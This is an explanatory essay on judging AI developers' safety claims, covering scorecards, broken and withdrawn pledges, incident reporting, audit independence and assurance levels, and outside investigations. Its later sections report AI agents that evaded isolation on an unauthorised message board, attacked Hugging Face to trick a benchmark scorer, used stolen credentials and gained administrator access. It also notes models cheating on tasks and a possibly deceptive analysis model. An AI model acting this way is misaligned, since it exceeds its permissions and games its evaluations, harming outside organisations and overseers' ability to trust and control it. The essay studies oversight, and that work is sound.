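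These scorers have their own views. The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and one of its reviewers runs a group that advocates AI regulation. One indicator rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still keep every promise it makes. One of the SaferAI researchers who scored the 12 policies had also led the work their criteria were based on.

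| Scorer | What it scored | Where the criteria came from | Anthropic's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of action | The wording of the White House commitments | 80% (second) |
| The Midas Project | Fulfilment of the Seoul promise | The promise itself, with grades for quality | B- (first) |
| Stelling and colleagues | Strength of the written policy | Practice in other high-risk industries | 34% (first) |
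| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices in general | The institute's own list, weighted by reviewers | C+ (first) |

Anthropic ranks about the same on all four scorecards, but its marks vary widely. A customer can reasonably use the scorecards to compare Anthropic with its rivals, but none of them gives the probability that Anthropic will keep its next promise or tests whether a company's statements are true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a company that lied convincingly could earn a good grade.

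### Pledges broken, missed and withdrawn

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team worked on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. According to Obsolete, Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power, and one of its leaders, Jan Leike, said when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

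An outsider cannot prove that OpenAI broke this pledge. The four years had not ended when it disbanded the team, only OpenAI knew how much computing power it had and how it was used, and the company could have counted safety work by other teams. But a company that was going to fall short would be far more likely to disband the team within a year than one that was going to keep the pledge. OpenAI could have made the pledge easy to check by publishing how much computing power it had set aside each quarter.

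In mid-April 2025, Google still had not published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the best model then available. It published the model card later, so a scorer who asks whether Google published a card will count the promise as kept, even though it failed customers who had to choose a model before the card came out.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same month without a system card, explaining that it was "not a frontier model". Obsolete points out that the company had earlier released its research tool Deep Research weeks before the safety report, and that this report calls the tool a frontier model. OpenAI may have had sound technical reasons for treating the two products differently. But a developer that promises reports for "frontier" models and also decides which models are frontier can exempt a model from the promise by not calling it frontier.

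Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe, whatever its rivals did. Before that commitment had ever required a pause, Anthropic replaced it with one to consider pausing, depending partly on competitors. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

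A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But Anthropic could have foreseen this when it made the promise. The original commitment was valuable to outsiders because it did not depend on what competitors did, and Anthropic removed that feature as its models were becoming much more powerful.

How a scorer treats withdrawn promises can change the result considerably. Suppose a developer keeps six promises, breaks one and withdraws three before they fall due. Ignoring the withdrawn promises gives a 78% chance that it will keep the next one, and counting them as failures gives 58%. The higher figure suits a customer who needs the promise to last a month, but a regulator that plans to rely on it for years should use the lower one.

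A developer that is open about changing a safety commitment deserves some credit, because people can then stop relying on the old promise. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it dropped a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, welcomed the revision overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Stelling and colleagues found that some other policies had also weakened without a clear explanation. Without a published list of changes, an outsider has to compare the old and new versions line by line.

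Some newer promises are almost impossible to break. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company committed to going first. If those conditions never arise, the companies will have kept their word without doing anything, and this should not count as evidence that their other promises are reliable.

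### How quickly developers report their failures

An incident at Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, shows why the time a developer takes to discover an incident should be counted separately from the time it takes to report it. OpenAI's systems gained access to a Medicare portal in June 2026. The company learned of this in August, 32 to 91 days later, and told the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after learning of it.

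The longer delay reflects how well OpenAI monitored its systems. It also makes later reassurances less credible. If a company can take two months to discover an incident, its statement that it knows of none from the past month is very weak evidence that none occurred.

The delay after discovery reflects the company's willingness to report. OpenAI could easily have spent ten days finding out what had happened. Forty days would be much harder to excuse, because the people running the portal could not look for damage until they knew about the access. The day in August when OpenAI learned of the access therefore makes a big difference to its record.

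### Costly acts

Developers can also gain credibility by doing something that a less trustworthy company would avoid. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The disclosure is strong evidence of candour if the breaches were unlikely to come out otherwise, but weak evidence if they were likely to, because even a secretive company might disclose a breach that it expected a victim to make public.

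Anthropic's disclosure probably falls in between. The organisations might have found traces of the break-ins but might not have connected them with Anthropic. The company also had reasons to disclose the break-ins that month. OpenAI's agents had just attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so people were likely to ask whether other developers' tests had gone wrong. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and investors could have sued if it had hidden a breach it knew about.

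OpenAI lost sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns in September 2026, so that decision is better evidence of its priorities than a statement that safety comes first. The loss was limited, since Zvi's *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra among the company's new models before the end of the year. That does not make the decision insincere, because a company fixing a real problem would also have released a successor once it thought the problem was solved.

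An outside test offers some support for that reading. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the security company Gray Swan gave models 25 tasks that they could score well on by cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. This doesn't show that the delay helped, because Gray Swan didn't run the same test on GPT-6.1, and cheating on tasks is only one kind of unsafe behaviour. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter also joined OpenAI's board, which made him chair of its safety committee in 2024, though Gray Swan says that it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings.

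Both companies may well have acted for the sake of their reputations, but customers benefit from a disclosed breach or a withheld model whatever the motive. They still need to know whether an opportunist would have done the same. In Sobel's theory, an opportunist will accept a large loss now if trust will be worth more later. For Anthropic, a few days of bad publicity was a small loss compared with the money at stake in its share sale. An act that cost a company a large part of its future income would be much stronger evidence, but neither company's act did.

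### Keeping the records separate

A developer's accuracy about test results, record of keeping promises and speed in reporting failures can differ greatly, so readers should judge a claim by the part of the record that matches it. They should judge Anthropic's next count of software flaws by its earlier counts. In those counts, most of the reviewed flaws were real, Claude had overrated their severity, and the company corrected some of its totals without being forced to. Its withdrawal of the pause pledge matters little to whether the next count is right, but it matters a great deal to whether a regulator should rely on the company's next long-term commitment.

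A developer's record on one kind of claim can affect how far readers should trust its other claims. If a company deliberately falsified a test result, readers should also trust its promises and incident reports less, because it has shown that it is willing to deceive them. An honest mistake in a test gives them much less reason to doubt those promises and reports, because it mainly suggests carelessness with tests.

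Separating the records leaves few cases in each. If a developer has kept two out of three promises that required sacrifice, the formula gives a 60% chance that it will keep the next, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 93%. A promise can be added to the record only if it is clear enough to score. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI later allowed "at least some form of embedded evaluators". Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how much access an evaluator must have to count as embedded.

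*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline makes part of the scoring simple, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company for its auditor's name, though the name will not show what the auditor is allowed to see.

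## What an independent check needs before its result can be relied on

A company can hire an outside evaluator and still control most of the result. It can pick an evaluator known to be lenient, supply a safer model than the one it sells, allow a week for work that needs three months, or keep bad findings private. A customer who reads that a model passed "independent testing" also needs to know the terms of the test.

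### Who appoints and pays the evaluator

An evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to please the developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how this incentive can arise without fraud. One developer may provide most of an evaluator's contracts, or the evaluator's staff may own shares in the developer from an earlier job or hope to work there. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and it ignored signs of fraud.

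Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out how private auditors could check the developers of the most advanced models. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between developers and audit firms to go through a waiting period. They also insist that payment not depend on the result. Even so, an auditor on a flat fee may still be lenient with a client in the hope of another contract.

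In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to its independence. An auditor whose clients all pay the same would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, or eleven to keep each below 10%. So few companies build frontier models that Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems. Those organisations would gain work or influence if developers adopted the researchers' proposals.

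Refusing payment reduces an evaluator's dependence on developers but does not end it. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which developers charge for use. A developer that disliked METR's findings could give it less access or fewer tokens next time.

### The right model and the right records

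At the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer, according to Brundage and colleagues. They could send requests to a model and read the answers, but they couldn't tell from this whether they were testing the version that mattered. A developer may run several versions at once, including internal ones with wider permissions, so an evaluator may correctly find the public version safe and never learn about a dangerous one. The public version can also become riskier after the test if the developer connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter.

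The paper calls it an abstraction error when an evaluator treats a finding about one part as if it described the whole. For instance, an evaluator who tests only the public service may not notice that the developer stores the model's weights carelessly.

Evaluators also need records. If a developer reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests, an evaluator with access only to the model can run a new test, but needs the logs to find out whether the developer ran the old one ten times and reported the best score. In records of computing use, a large block of unexplained time may mean that the company has trained a model it did not disclose. The paper recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, much as Milgrom's customer does when a salesman stays silent.

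Giving evaluators deeper access also makes leaks and theft more likely. Companies preparing a merger manage a similar problem by letting a small team read confidential files in a closed digital environment. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software designed to protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

### Skill, freedom and time

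A reassuring result is weak evidence if the evaluator would probably have missed a problem. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw. A skilled tester would find such a flaw 90% of the time and a beginner 20% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. If the test finds nothing, the customer can be 91% sure that the model has no serious flaw if the tester was skilled, but only 56% sure if the tester was a beginner.

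Few organisations have all the skills an independent check requires, since someone who can judge a model's advice on growing a virus may know nothing about computer networks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole result. Evaluators also lack settled methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, is trying to agree on some (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026).

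Even a skilled evaluator can miss problems if the developer chooses the tests. A model that refuses every plain request for malicious software may help with the same request when a user splits it into ten harmless-looking steps. An evaluator hired only to confirm the developer's test would not check for this. Evaluators therefore need to choose their own tests, decide what counts as a failure and investigate unexpected results.

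Evaluators need to keep their questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. Evaluators can plant recognisable strings of text among the questions and check later whether a model has learned the strings.

An evaluator that is free to choose its measures could try twenty and report only the most striking result. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and pass marks before the results are known. An evaluator can do this for the main tests and label any other findings as exploratory.

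Evaluators need time partly because they have to repeat tests. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed auditors, points out that the same input can produce different outputs, so nobody can verify a system by running a test once. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of attempts, an evaluator with time for 50 attempts has a 61% chance of never seeing it. With 500 attempts, that chance falls below 1%.

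Results also go out of date, because a developer can change its system days after the evaluator has finished. The evaluator should therefore state which version and settings its conclusion covers, and the conclusion should lapse when either changes.

### The right to publish bad news

Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can have a large say in what is published and when. Developers sometimes don't name the evaluators they used. Suppose a developer hires five evaluators, each as likely to reach an unfavourable conclusion as a favourable one. The developer has a 97% chance of getting at least one favourable report. If it can suppress the unfavourable ones, readers would get a misleading picture even if every evaluator was honest and skilled.

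A fair contract would give the developer a fixed period to correct factual errors and request the removal of dangerous details, but no veto over the conclusion. Canada's AI safety institute similarly wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their purpose and methods but to withhold details such as working ways to bypass a model's safeguards, according to a summary by its British counterpart, UK AISI.

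### The four AI Assurance Levels

Few checks meet all these requirements, but a check that meets only some of them can still be useful if readers know which ones. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how little their conclusions depend on trusting the company.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access | Deception it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
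| AAL-1 (limited) | Most of the company's formal statements | A few weeks or months of requests to several versions of one system, with the option of turning off some safeguards; a few internal documents | No intentional deception, though it can catch glaring gaps |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Months of partial access to key systems; samples of logs; computing records; staff interviews | Selective reporting of test results in the areas sampled, but not sophisticated fraud |
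| AAL-3 (high) | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Years of full access to every model, with authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4 (very high) | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

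Suppose a developer has secretly trained a second model without safeguards. An AAL-1 auditor would ask for a list of the company's models and accept it without checking. An AAL-2 auditor would look at some computing records but would probably miss the model if the company had taken care to hide it. AAL-3 auditors would compare the company's total computing use with the models they knew about, and would find a large hidden model unless somebody had tampered with the monitoring. AAL-4 auditors would also inspect the hardware.

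In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 and recommended it as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. They considered neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 technically or organisationally feasible yet. They suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

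By that judgement, even the best audits of the time could not exclude intentional deception, which is what a distrustful reader worries about most. The paper concedes that some other industries would not call an AAL-1 check an audit at all. An honest AAL-1 conclusion might be that the auditors found no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. If the developer then says in a press release that "independent auditors found our model safe", it is claiming far more than the auditors did.

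### AEF-1 and the EU Code of Practice

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, turns some of the requirements for a reliable independent check into agreed terms. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard forbids payment that depends on the result, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and protects their freedom to choose methods. Some of these terms benefit evaluators as well as readers.

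AEF-1 covers how an evaluation should proceed once a developer has agreed to one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also addresses whether an evaluation is required. According to the Commission, the Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to a few providers of the most advanced models. The Decoder reported that an early draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and suggested the EU's AI Office as one of the testers.

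According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign the final version must have independent external evaluators test their models, with two exemptions. One exempts a developer that shows its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code. This makes sense for a minor update, but the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, and two models with the same scores can differ in behaviour that the benchmarks don't measure.

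The other exemption applies when a developer cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. This is easier to claim when there are fewer evaluators. A developer could also cause the difficulty by offering terms that no careful evaluator would accept. A regulator could prevent this by asking to see the offer and comparing it with AEF-1.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also supports outside assessments, but only "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developer. The Code and *Frontier AI Auditing* both support audits, but they should not count as two separate endorsements, because Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel helped lead the Code's drafting and co-wrote the paper.

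### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Neither document shows how much difference the rules on payment and appointment make. Researchers have tested this in audits of factory pollution in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row.

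Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The new rules applied to the audits of 2009 and 2010:

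1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

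Towards the end, the researchers also had engineers back-check a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but the back-checks found that 41% were. The auditors' readings also clustered just inside the limit, where they would attract little attention. About 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

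Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. By a rough calculation from the study's averages, about 56% of readings under the old rules were truly within the limit, and a report of compliance was correct at most 66% of the time, so the regulator learned little from it. The same calculation shows that under the new rules, such a report was correct up to 92% of the time.

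Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. More honest auditors joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the improvement. The improvement was incomplete, because 39% of the particle readings under the new rules still fell just inside the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules also made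 the average effect larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not assigned it at random. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if there were no back-checks, and auditors would still gain clients by being known as lenient if they were not assigned to plants at random.

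AI regulators could copy much of this design, for example by having a second team repeat some of an evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the same model. But AI has far fewer qualified evaluators to assign than the 42 audit firms Gujarat had in the first year. Engineers in Gujarat could also take a second reading at the same chimney, whereas nobody can directly measure the chance of a rare catastrophe. Plants in Gujarat also had reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator acted on what it learned and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

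### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest. Before the financial crash of 2008, banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to grade them. A bank that disliked a grade could take its business to a more compliant agency, as Scholl explains in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The agencies gave the top grade, AAA, to bundles that didn't deserve it. The government had certified the agencies, but the penalties they faced came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten their survival.

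The crash alone does not prove that the agencies were biased, because bad forecasts could also have produced bad ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that provide better evidence of bias. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged securities more accurately than its business-minded ratings team, and that the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

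### A market of licensed auditors

Some reformers want AI developers to choose among competing private auditors under government control. Fathom has proposed a version of this, as have Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who has an interest in how regulators treat his company. In Scholl's outline, the government sets the safety results developers must achieve and licenses organisations to verify them. A developer that volunteers must obtain a certificate from one of these organisations and in return gets some protection from lawsuits. An organisation that fails to ensure the required results can lose its licence.

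There are good arguments for using private auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that private firms can adapt faster to new models. Dividing the work also prevents any one institution from having too much power over AI. Supporters of an audit market add that auditors would compete to find better ways to measure safety.

Scholl argues that licensed auditors would compete to please developers. A developer will prefer the auditor that certifies its model fastest and most cheaply, so an auditor that does more than the minimum will lose clients. The threat of losing a licence may come too late to prevent this. Suppose leniency earns an auditor an extra $2 million a year, and no disaster exposes it for ten years. By then it has earned an extra $20 million, so the threat of losing a licence worth $15 million would not have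 deterred it.

Random assignment would remove auditors' reason to be lenient, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve audits. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment could not compete for plants, but the most accurate earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate, which suggests that randomly assigned auditors can still compete on accuracy. An AI regulator could likewise give more work or higher pay to evaluators whose findings hold up when another team repeats the tests. Evaluators might then avoid unusual tests that are hard to repeat, so the regulator would also need to reward them for finding new problems.

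Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very tentatively, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. Even the smallest contribution would pay for at least 16 AAL-1 audits, so cost should not be a serious obstacle.

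The fund would need protection from its donors. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial funding and an independent non-profit to run the fund. They would also require evaluators to change clients after a set period. Rotation may help a little, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting under the old rules.

Brundage and colleagues propose adding a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States created for accounting firms after Enron. It would be more like Gujarat's back-checks if it repeated some of the auditors' tests as well as reading their paperwork. Brundage and colleagues would also require someone other than the audited company to fund AAL-3 audits.

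A licensing scheme probably needs both independent payment and repeat testing. If developers still chose and paid their auditors, the scheme would keep the central weakness of Gujarat's old rules and of the credit rating agencies. A government licence would then make the certificates look more reliable than they were.

### A test for security results at a product launch

Customers often have to judge a security result from a product announcement, long before anybody publishes a full audit. Five questions reveal most of what they need to know. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, launches a tool for finding software flaws with this claim:

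> In independent tests, Larkfield 4 found 48 serious vulnerabilities in popular open-source software, including flaws that experts had missed for a decade.

The announcement answers none of the five questions, so a customer sends them to the company and gets these replies:

| Question | Larkfield's reply | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Did the evaluator fix the question in advance? | Yes, it registered a plan to search 60 named projects for a week | Nobody chose the successful projects afterwards |
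| What is the full denominator? | The tool made 1,200 reports, and the evaluator checked them all | Only 4% of the reports were serious flaws |
| How did older models and existing tools do? | Larkfield 3 found 41 of the flaws, and a free scanner found 30 of them in 200 reports | The new version added seven flaws to the old one's total |
| Who paid the evaluator? | Larkfield paid a flat fee and could veto publication | Less favourable tests may exist |
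| Can others rerun the evidence? | Yes, for the 35 flaws that have patches | Outsiders can confirm most of the count now |

The original claim may be true, but it makes the product look much better than the replies do. If each report takes an hour to check, a customer would spend 25 hours for every serious flaw found with Larkfield 4 and less than seven with the free scanner. A small team should start with the free scanner. Larkfield 4 found 18 serious flaws that the scanner missed, so a bank might reasonably pay for it as well, but the bank should first ask for any test results that Larkfield chose not to publish.

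## How outside checks of AI developers have worked in practice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' records. The researchers published their findings and the terms they had worked under, so readers can judge how much to rely on them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI brought in two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, while its own investigation was under way. It announced their involvement on 29 July, the day the three parties agreed on terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part and whether the agents tried to hide their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had published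 a day earlier as a guide to investigating such incidents.

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether ExploitGym, the benchmark the agents were attempting, had contributed to their misbehaviour. Finding the benchmark at fault would have suited OpenAI, but the question was reasonable, because some tasks were impossible and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually working on those.

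The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in their data, the company invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample was a poor guide to how many agents joined the attack, because the search was more likely to miss those that stayed out. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

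The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a good test for missing transcripts, but the messages also came from OpenAI, so the test could not have revealed an agent that was absent from both sets of records.

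METR took no payment, but the researchers used about $400,000 of free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that helped them analyse the records. They also depended on OpenAI, which raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off filters that had obstructed their work on hacking.

The outside evaluators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the incident was much larger than people had believed. An evaluator that wanted to please OpenAI would have been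 unlikely to publish such a finding, which is a good reason to believe it.

### What the investigators could not check

The agreement left out some of the questions that mattered most to OpenAI's reputation. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. They also did not examine similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but not of whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier.

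OpenAI also chose the dates. It told the researchers that it started the period on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to Artifactory, the software store that the agents later used as a message board. The researchers could not confirm this. They also could not question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could ask for more data but could not search the company's systems themselves.

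METR had called for much more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

Three researchers could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were millions of tokens long. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They spotted several errors in it. One copy left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A third described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that this was malicious.

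GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The researchers wrote that they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Using a model from another developer would have reduced this risk, although OpenAI might have objected to sending its records to a competitor.

### Who controlled the published account

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model.

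Two terms made these cuts less harmful. The researchers could describe the scope and conditions of their work, and they could warn readers if OpenAI had removed something important without letting them say so. They state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI's power to redact put pressure on Wijk and colleagues, but so did their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, which they admit influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their voluntary admission suggests that readers should trust the report's facts more than its tone, which is often grateful to OpenAI.

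A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. The board doesn't need a company's invitation, so it has less reason to worry about being invited back.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, 26 August, agrees with the outside investigation on the main facts and also attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model. The two findings are not independent, because OpenAI based its account partly on the outside investigation and both relied on OpenAI's records. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their agreement.

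OpenAI's report covers events that the outside researchers had agreed not to examine. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, and how another model used signing keys they had left behind to create a new administrator credential. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI dated the behaviour to more than two months before the attack. It called the incident as much a failure of alignment (the agents pursued the wrong aims) as of security.

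These admissions are probably true, since they make OpenAI look worse. But they are weaker evidence that the company admitted everything, because no outsider had checked for omissions.

The outside report is more useful than OpenAI's for judging the agents' motives. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, complains that OpenAI's report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning. The outside report includes enough of that reasoning for readers to disagree with the report's interpretation.

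### Reviews behind closed doors

In a different check at OpenAI that summer, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. From 21 July to 11 August, they could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses.

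OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The researchers had agreed not to disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary, so readers could not tell whether the summary left out something important. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They could have checked the fixes in a short second visit without revealing anything to attackers.

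In METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, by contrast, Anthropic writes the main report and METR comments on it. For its first such review, in 2025, METR read internal documents, interviewed key employees and received written answers to questions. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of the company's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

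METR tries to mark each place where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see. This helps readers tell which conclusions they could check against the public report and which they have to take on trust. The number of hidden passages is less informative, since one missing figure could matter more than four missing paragraphs. When reviewers also report where they disagreed with the company and what it changed in response, readers can see whether the review had any effect.

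METR has also assessed four developers together. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. The assessment was not tied to a product launch, so it could cover models that the companies were using only internally. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which private facts METR could disclose in the public version, so any of them could keep an embarrassing one out.

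### When the evaluators fail

Outside testers can cause the kind of harm they are looking for. During tests in 2026 that involved Irregular, a security firm, a misconfiguration allowed AI models to reach the systems of real companies. In a hacking test, a model normally attacks an imitation of a company's network. If somebody leaves an internet connection open, the model may attack a real company as if it were part of the exercise.

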